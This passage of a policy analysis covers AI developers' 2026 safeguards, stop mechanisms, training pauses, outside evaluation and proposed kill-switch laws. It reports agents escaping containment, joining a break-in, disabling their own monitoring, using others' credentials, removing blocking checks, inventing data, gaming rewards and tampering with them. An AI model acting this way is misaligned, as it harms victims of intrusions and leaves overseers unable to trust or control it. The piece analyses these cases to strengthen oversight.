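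The September alert is better evidence about detection than either replay because nobody had arranged it and the staff who built the monitor had not seen that incident. The alert still came within about 15 minutes. But it is only one case, and OpenAI later found similar ones that its monitor had rated too low. Developers could learn more from replays by withholding some incidents from the team that builds the monitor, so that its score on them is a fair test.

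### Simulating a release

Replays cover known failures, but a developer about to release a model wants to know about new ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing. The simulation uses anonymised real conversations to compare how different models behave.

Real conversations, which ShutdownMod also used, should make the test harder to recognise. Head Topics reports that more capable models increasingly recognise tests from artificial data or surroundings. A developer can still see whether a new model does worse than the one it replaces on the same material, even if neither score predicts the exact rate in real use.

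Simulations that replay recorded conversations can miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a simulation of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would see about 1,000 cases daily. The recorded user also can't respond when a new model takes the conversation somewhere else, which is a bigger problem for long agent tasks than for short questions.

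In adversarial auditing, agents deliberately try to provoke rare behaviour. OpenAI's audits have found models using another person's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing substitute data without telling the user. OpenAI acknowledges that these findings show the behaviour is possible but not how common it is. It also warns that the evidence that justified trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

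### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Comparisons with other developers must use different kinds of evidence. Anthropic took hours to withdraw Fable 5 in June, but that time can't be compared with OpenAI's 35 seconds, which are counted only after all the decisions have been made and cover a single research job. Still, the withdrawal was a real stop that worked under pressure, and OpenAI has published no similar record for Control Room.

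The three break-ins during Anthropic's tests support the same lesson about containment that OpenAI drew. A perimeter around the whole cluster would probably have made the set-up mistake behind the break-ins harmless, because isolation would no longer have depended on setting up each test correctly.

Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro is evidence about asking a model to stop, but it doesn't show how quickly Google could cut off thousands of agents that ignored the request. So neither company's results can confirm or contradict OpenAI's claims about a central stop system.

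### The numbers OpenAI has not published

CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those interventions followed false alerts. OpenAI has also published no independent measurements of the system under different operating conditions, and no outside security assessment of whether every route to a model passes through the check. Outsiders therefore have to take the 35-second design limit on trust.

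Some of this is understandable, because Control Room was new when OpenAI announced it and a detailed list of its weaknesses would help attackers. But neither reason justifies withholding simple counts for long. A developer could report, for example, that it stopped 40 jobs in a quarter, that 25 of the alerts were false and that the slowest halt took 33 seconds. These figures would not show attackers how to defeat the system.

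Drills would supply most of the missing numbers. Staff could choose running jobs at random, order a stop without warning the team, and record the time until the last output. After 300 such drills without a failure, the failure rate would be below about 1%, provided the jobs were varied enough to count as independent. A few drills should cut off Control Room itself to check that the engines refuse requests. Others should begin with a realistic alert sent to the on-call staff at an inconvenient hour, because that step took two and a half hours in September.

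## What safeguards have cost, and whether developers kept pace

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about how their safeguards have set back development than about how often those safeguards work. Most of the durations below come from the companies' own accounts, including Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The exception is the shelved release, which Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. An RL environment is a practice task with its tools and scoring rules, and pretraining is the first long stage of training.

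| Developer and time (2026) | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Part of Mythos Preview's RL training | Three days of training discarded | Training from an earlier saved copy |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Repairs to existing environments |
| Anthropic, spring | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams | Security, reliability and privacy work |
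| OpenAI, after July 20 | RL training on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Some research under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 | Internal ones, after a brief pause |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Other RL environments |
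| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security testing |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI's summer delays resulted from the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reaches the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any of its development over safety. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far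 from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast.

Most of the chips stayed in use, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the week after August 7, when the company restricted Astra to higher-security environments. The number of chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, but the number allocated to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand and that total use fell by only about 2%.

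Researchers had apparently switched to models with fewer restrictions. A pause on one model therefore disrupts work less than its length suggests, but it also improves safety less if the substitutes are risky too. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI already knew that its other models could cause serious trouble.

The September pause covered more of the company's work. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. This pause and the two-week one in summer together took up 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1.

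OpenAI used the pause to patch software and tighten its network. After July, it had kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. OpenAI could have run the same tests without pausing, but its models would have kept training behind faulty barriers.

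OpenAI gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already paid to train. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The commercial loss is hard to estimate, because OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Sol to sell and had launched GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

### What monitoring costs

Unlike a pause, monitoring uses computing power permanently. OpenAI's estimate of a 20% overhead applies only to the inference it monitors, and the company says the overhead varies substantially between jobs. If all of a laboratory's computing were monitored inference, a 20% overhead would leave 1/1.2, or about 83%, for the work itself. If monitored inference made up half of the computing, about 91% would be left.

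How much that loss matters depends on how fast the supply of computing grows. If it doubles every year and progress depends on nothing else, the laboratory would need about three months to make up for the 20% overhead, or about seven weeks if monitored inference is half of its work. On these rough assumptions, permanent monitoring delays a developer more than OpenAI's two training pauses combined, though it attracts far less attention.

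Safeguards can also disrupt customers' work. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost" in the model's system card. It has also warned that the monitoring system may wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. In the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, the task stops. A business that runs agents overnight could therefore lose a night's work to a false alarm.

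### Anthropic's delays

Much of Anthropic's spending on safeguards came before any public incident. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. For example, it added excessive disclaimers, which earned a reward meant for honesty.

By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. Automated reviewers flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. The company froze changes for about a month in April, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

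Reviewers may need a freeze on new environments to catch up. In an invented example, a company adds 100 environments a week and its reviewers can clear 80, so 400 are waiting after 20 weeks. Clearing that backlog would take five weeks with no new environments. Better software helps reviewers clear more, but not many more if people still have to judge the difficult cases.

To test the value of the vetting, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments in which it knew models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Training on environments with known faults is an extreme case, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of letting a few bad ones through, but it still suggests that the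 vetting was worth the month it took.

During the same spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each spent two months on that work, it took 25 years of engineering time in total. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the move alongside the pauses that followed the summer's incidents, but Anthropic describes it as part of a security effort that began in early April. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside partners, and the break-ins it disclosed in July happened in a partner's test environment. A large safety effort is therefore weak evidence of protection unless the developer can show that it covered the right places.

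Statements about pauses can also mislead. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A pause that long had probably begun before August 19, so anyone comparing the two companies that day could have wrongly concluded that only OpenAI had needed to stop.

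Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the longest of these training delays on November 30. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the next models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from building capabilities to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but not nearly all.

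Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the exact length of this delay and how much it slows the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The article also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, in the prospectus it filed in October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

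### Whether progress slowed

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. About 11 of those 13 months came before the tightening of safeguards in July 2026, and Astra was already in training by then, so the rise is weak evidence that OpenAI kept its pace after adding strong safeguards.

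The index is also too coarse to show the effect of the pauses. At 16 points a year, a two-week pause sets a developer back about 0.6 of a point and a six-week delay about 1.8, which is too little to detect from a handful of releases several months apart.

Even a longer record would not include a version of OpenAI without the safeguards for comparison. Other things changed at the same time, including the amount of work done by agents. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. If the agents' help made research 25% faster while new safeguards made it 20% slower, the two effects would cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and it would look as if the safeguards had not slowed research.

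Later evidence has the same weakness. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate shows that safeguards had not stopped Anthropic's progress, but without them the company might have been improving its models at, say, two and a half times the previous year's pace.

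Anthropic also kept releasing models. It launched Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so the gap between versions shrank from 84 days to 69. But version numbers don't show how much a model improved, and most of the gains may have come from work begun before the summer. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run until January, so the delay cannot affect a released model before 2027.

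Developers could estimate much better how much a new control slows research if they introduced it in stages. If half of the research teams got a stricter review process a month before the others, the company could compare how many experiments each group completed. Delaying an urgent fix for some teams would be irresponsible, but this approach would work for a mainly procedural change.

### Whether guardrails can replace a slowdown

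By September, people in the industry were arguing about the pace of the whole field as well as individual pauses. The hardest question was whether better safeguards could make a general slowdown unnecessary.

OpenAI argues for continuing development because it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, which would let safeguards improve along with capabilities. A general slowdown would then delay better defences as well as more dangerous models. Some evidence supports this argument. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get prohibited help with hacking, the refusal rate rose from 59% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% with Astra. Agents also found the weaknesses in OpenAI's network in September.

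But Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol was, according to its system card, so one safeguard weakened as another improved. OpenAI says that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and promises to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe. It said the purpose of its August delays was "not to stop progress" but to keep its safeguards ahead. Its position is therefore that safeguards can usually replace a slowdown, with pauses when they fall behind.

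Amodei thinks those occasions will become too frequent for each company to handle alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to Cyprus Mail. He wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but he still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

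The best argument for his view is that some safety work takes time that more computing power cannot shorten. People have to investigate an incident, agree on what caused it, retrain the model and check the result. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed, and that monitoring and preventing reward-gaming get harder as models advance. If each round of safety work takes longer while new models arrive sooner, a developer falls behind even if its safeguards keep improving.

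Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, went further, telling Reuters in the article that Cyprus Mail carried that there is "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them". Taken literally, this is too strong, because OpenAI's monitor noticed the September escape quickly. But staff took hours to end the run, and human reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some of the training environments that automated monitors had flagged. Software can watch a very large number of agents, but the number of people available to judge its warnings cannot grow as quickly.

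Some people who want more caution think Amodei doesn't go far enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough for systems far more capable than people. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far such systems may exceed human intelligence, which would restrict how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it develops.

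Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects a slowdown. If AI experiments have become unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, so he has an obvious interest in continued growth. His argument has some force, because slowing every laboratory is an odd remedy if only one is dangerous. But by August every major laboratory had reported cyber incidents. If those incidents count as unsafe, Huang's rule would stop the whole industry, which is much more drastic than what Amodei wants.

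Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that each laboratory should set its own pace because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. The delays of 2026 partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic decided to pause without any industry-wide agreement. But liability works only when somebody can trace the harm, and in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases nobody could at first. Liability is therefore a weak incentive when even the developer does not know what its agents have done.

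David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Tom's Hardware summarises, he argues that the company's practice of fixing problems only once they emerge effectively guarantees failures. He wants laboratories to build in redundancy, as aviation and nuclear engineering do. OpenAI had earlier defended its approach in an account of the long-running model, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, saying that limited deployment let it find and close gaps before it widened access.

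Both are partly right. No test before release would have found everything that limited use revealed, and aviation also learned from its crashes. Redundancy matters because it keeps a single failure small enough to learn from. Anthropic concedes that before its incidents it largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. This supports Robinson's complaint about missing redundancy and extends it beyond OpenAI.

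### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Developers could do much more to establish whether safeguards improve as fast as capabilities. For each new model, they could publish the share of serious misbehaviour that their monitors miss, measured on incidents the monitors' designers had not seen. If that share rose over several generations, it would seriously weaken OpenAI's case. If it fell while the models became more capable, it would weaken Amodei's case for a general slowdown. The two published comparisons between Astra and Sol point in different directions.

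If liability is enough of an incentive, as Zuckerberg claims, laboratories should often delay work before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's freeze in April and its November delay fit that prediction, but OpenAI's two pauses each followed an incident.

Other parts of the dispute are about values, so better monitoring data cannot settle them. People who agree on every probability may still disagree about how much risk to accept for earlier medical advances, or about whether an authoritarian government leading in AI would be worse than a greater chance of losing control of AI.

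### Competition and the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises the company's reasoning that the world becomes less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in 2025. According to AI News, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

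These changes are strong evidence that competition weakens promises, because both companies put the exception in writing, but they are weaker evidence about how companies act. After abandoning its pledge, Anthropic held back Mythos until June, which Amodei later estimated had probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months. It then delayed pretraining in November, although by his account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

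Anthropic could afford the second delay unusually well. It had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so investors may not have been rewarding caution. The rise still shows that a company can announce a delay without its share price falling.

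OpenAI is under more financial pressure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue in November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The article's sources mostly blame the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Whether the pauses also contributed is unknown, but a company behind on revenue has more reason to release its next model on time.

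A company that slows down alone also has to worry that a rival will keep going. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a letter in which about 1,337 employees of the major Western laboratories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. A shared limit would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, provided each laboratory could verify that the others were complying.

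## Outside assessment, public trust and legal requirements

Rival laboratories, customers and governments can rely on a developer's safeguards only as far as someone outside the company can check them. Most outside assessments so far are based on what the developers publish. Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit, released one such assessment in August 2026. Its founders, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, both used to work at OpenAI, Adler as a safety researcher and Hedley as an adviser on policy and ethics.

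### Grades based on public documents

Guidelight examined dozens of reports on the safety practices of five developers and graded each company on six practices. The six include how the company contains its models, how well its monitoring works and how much third-party review it allows, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic each got a C+, the highest grade. Google got a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F.

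Google lost marks because it had not yet put its latest safety plans into effect, though Guidelight gave it some credit for having them. Guidelight found few concrete plans at xAI or Meta. It also warned that the companies as a group have too few preventive measures, so a misbehaving AI could disable their systems. OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled or weakened their own monitoring suggests this worry was reasonable. Adler told the newspaper that more active defences cost more and create more friction. The companies did not immediately respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

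A company may have a control plan without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025) recorded "No public control plan found" for both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that topped Guidelight's list nine months later. Both had published related commitments. Anthropic, for example, had promised that once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers, it would make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Over those nine months, the companies may have improved their safeguards or only published more about them, and either would raise a grade based on documents.

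A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it has no containment plan when more of the developers with plans publish them. Suppose half of all developers have a plan, and 60% of those publish it. Out of 100 developers, 30 publish a plan, 20 keep theirs private and 50 have none, so a silent developer has no plan with probability 50/70, or about 71%. If 90% of the developers with plans published them, that probability would be 50/55, or about 91%. A legal duty to publish would therefore make grades like Guidelight's more informative, even if no official inspected the plans. Publication still wouldn't show whether a plan works in practice, as OpenAI's escape in September demonstrated.

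Two assessments of public evidence can also disagree. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. A month later, Guidelight ranked xAI above Meta. The index is much broader than Guidelight's assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers also had survey answers from five of the companies, but xAI did not respond. A customer worried mainly about agents escaping should probably give Guidelight's narrower grades more weight.

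The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and its varied work with external testers. Two weeks after Axios reported the grades, the Hugging Face attack became public. Running many tests is good evidence that a developer is looking for dangerous capabilities, but it shows very little about whether the developer can run them safely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

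An evaluator who works inside an AI company can check things that documents do not reveal. In his September essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

The value of such a commitment depends mainly on which records the evaluators can read, whether they can test running systems, and who decides what they may publish. METR's investigation at OpenAI is the closest precedent, but OpenAI invited METR in after the attack. An embedded evaluator would be there before any attack and could look for problems nobody had reported.

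A small team of evaluators could find a problem on the scale of July's by reading a random sample of transcripts, without matching the size of OpenAI's own monitoring. About 700 of the company's tens of thousands of agents joined the attack. If there were 30,000 agents, that is 2.3% of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 91% chance of including at least one participant. The evaluators would have had to draw the sample while the test was running and recognise what they were reading.

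Embedded evaluators could also run unannounced stop drills. A drill every working day for three months, without a failure, would indicate a failure rate below about 5%. That bound is loose, but it would be independent of the company that built the switch.

The main objection is that evaluators who depend on a company for access won't be independent of it. METR was willing to contradict OpenAI, but a permanent evaluator would have a stronger reason to soften its findings, since a critical report could end the arrangement. Fixed terms would help, as would a right to publish anything except security details without the company's approval. Having someone other than the company choose the evaluators would help even more.

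One candidate for that role is an industry body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the financial body, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary organisation of AI developers would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision unless Congress required them.

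### Public trust

In an exit poll at the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report the poll in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and read the result as a mandate for lawmakers to act on AI.

The poll is poor evidence about trust in developers, though. It combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity prices or noise without having any view about runaway agents. It also measures how much voters cared, not how much they trusted anyone. And a single poll cannot show a change since July.

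Even with a good series of polls, it would be hard to tell what moved opinion. The Hugging Face attack became public on July 21. Within nine days in September, outside researchers exposed the agents' use of a German wiki, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal, and Amodei called for a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) attributes much of the pressure on Congress that month to Amodei's essay and to an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Repeating a June poll in early August could give a fair estimate of the effect of the Hugging Face news, but repeating it in late September would mix that effect with reactions to everything else, including developers' own warnings.

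An experiment could separate the effect of an incident on trust from the effect of late disclosure. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same account of a break-in, except that the company informs the victim the next day in one version and a month later in the other. Any difference in stated trust would then come from the delay. Reading one paragraph is very different from following months of news, so the size of the effect might not carry over to real incidents, but its direction probably would. The answer matters to developers because they can promise prompt disclosure much more confidently than they can promise that no agent will ever escape.

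The trust of a laboratory's own researchers matters as well as that of voters. Adler argues that weak controls could make these researchers less willing to experiment freely. He wants safeguards built into the development process so that they don't depend on the whims of whoever leads the company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct attempt to put a stop mechanism into law is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would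 also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to use those means, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that such incidents include a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

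Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion comes to roughly $137 million a day, so the ordinary fine would take 1.5% of it and the emergency fine 15%. A company earning only the minimum $500 million from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, less than the ordinary fine. The emergency fine looks large enough to make any of these companies obey, but the largest could keep paying the ordinary fine for a long time.

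The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that the company offers to third parties. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. As introduced, the bill would therefore require a kill switch mainly for public products, and OpenAI says it already has one for those.

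The exclusion is sensible because evaluators need to provoke dangerous behaviour, and they would do so less often if each success had to be reported to the government. But the exclusion could be limited to the test environment. Once an agent affects a computer that belongs to someone outside the test, the owner has suffered a real intrusion, whatever the developer was trying to measure.

A duty to maintain a stop mechanism also would not guarantee that it works. DHS would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules, which could require regular drills and outside verification of the results. Without drills, a company might discover that its switch is faulty only when it needs to use it, as OpenAI did on September 20.

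As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may be better in the next Congress, because the Democrats won both chambers and have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post in the House. President Trump, who could veto the bill, has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and in September dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown.

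### The FRONTIER Act and the states

A second House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), does more about independent checking. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to WLRN, a new under secretary of commerce could license those organisations to assess a company's practices and how it responds to the risks it detects. Government licensing would partly address the complaint that developers choose their own examiners, but a verifier that relies on developers for its fees might still be lenient with them.

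The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers work inside the laboratory, which the Kill Switch Act largely leaves out. It would probably have made no difference in July, because nobody in government knew about the attack while it was happening. Even a serious break-in at one company also may not count as a catastrophe.

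In September the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The largest dispute is over how far the bill should restrict state regulation. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary on November 19 under which stricter state laws would still apply, but the bill's text had not changed a week later. Lieu has said he would reject a federal limit on how strict state rules can be, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

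The outcome matters for stop mechanisms because some states are already considering independent checks. Governor Newsom's September order on emergency shutoffs could lead to a California law requiring outside audits, which the original FRONTIER Act might override. On September 23, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered new safeguards for the AI that the state buys, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems, as MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports. Oregon's approach would be harder to block because a state can refuse to buy a product without regulating its maker. Large private customers could set the same conditions.

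### Laws and promises already in place

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without such harm, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

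Neither law requires a developer to show that it can stop a model. Both deal with what happens after an incident, where deadlines are useful. OpenAI was silent about the Medicare portal for a month, and a 15-day deadline would have fallen halfway through that period if the case had met the definition of a reportable incident, which it probably didn't. Even then, the report would have gone to a state agency in California, and the portal's owner might still not have known. To build trust, lawmakers could add a separate duty to notify the affected system's owner.

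The European Commission has a stronger power over models that companies have already released. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 92 lets the Commission first evaluate the model, with access to the model itself, and appoint independent experts to do so. This outside testing checks whether the provider complies with the law and whether the model poses a systemic risk, but it doesn't routinely cover the off switch. A model withdrawn from the European market can also still run elsewhere, including on its developer's research computers.

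Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on September 29. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. If the auditor's work included stop drills, the accord could achieve more than either state law. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk only embarrassment.

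The federal government also reviews frontier models before launch, or plans to. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that officials met the leading developers on August 4 to discuss a framework for these reviews, with no plan to publish the details. Smaller laboratories object to the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Their objection is fair, because a company can't prepare for a review whose standards it hasn't seen. A government review also means little to members of the public who don't know what it checked. Some secrecy is justified, since detailed tests for weapons knowledge could help people who want to misuse it, but publishing the pass mark for a shutdown drill would reveal nothing dangerous.

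| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it provides on stopping a model | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Duty to maintain a stop mechanism, DHS power to order its use | Depends on rules DHS would write |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House | Commerce power to suspend development | Licensed outside organisations review safety practices |
| Newsom's order | Signed in September | Recommendations on emergency shutoffs | Experts to advise on independent checks |
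| Oregon's order | Signed in September | Possible kill switch for some state purchases | Independent safety reviews |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | In force, and from January 2027 | Incident plans and reports, no required stop mechanism | No required test of a stop |
| EU AI Act | In force | Commission power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission or experts it appoints evaluate the model |
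| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | External auditor |

Developers say they want clearer rules than these. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and described them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules". A company that wants to be regulated could begin by stating how reliably and how quickly its stop mechanism should work, and who should measure this.

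### Whether the law should require a stop mechanism

Lieu describes the kill switch as a narrow measure that leaves companies free to build what they like. He and Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, both said in October that slowing AI development was not an option, but that developers should be required to have a way to shut down a dangerous system. A legal duty would also address the competitive problem that weakened the companies' own promises to pause, because every covered developer would have to pay for the mechanism. And it would name an official with the authority to order a stop, whereas Perez found that existing law mostly does not.

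One weakness is that a provider cannot stop copies it doesn't host, so a shutdown order would not affect copies that people have already downloaded to their own machines. Lieu's argument for urgency, in "‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), concerns closed-weight models, which run on computers that the developer or its partners control. The revenue test might also exempt the newest and most capable models for months, since a model released in September has earned nothing in the previous year, unless the rules treat successive versions as one system.

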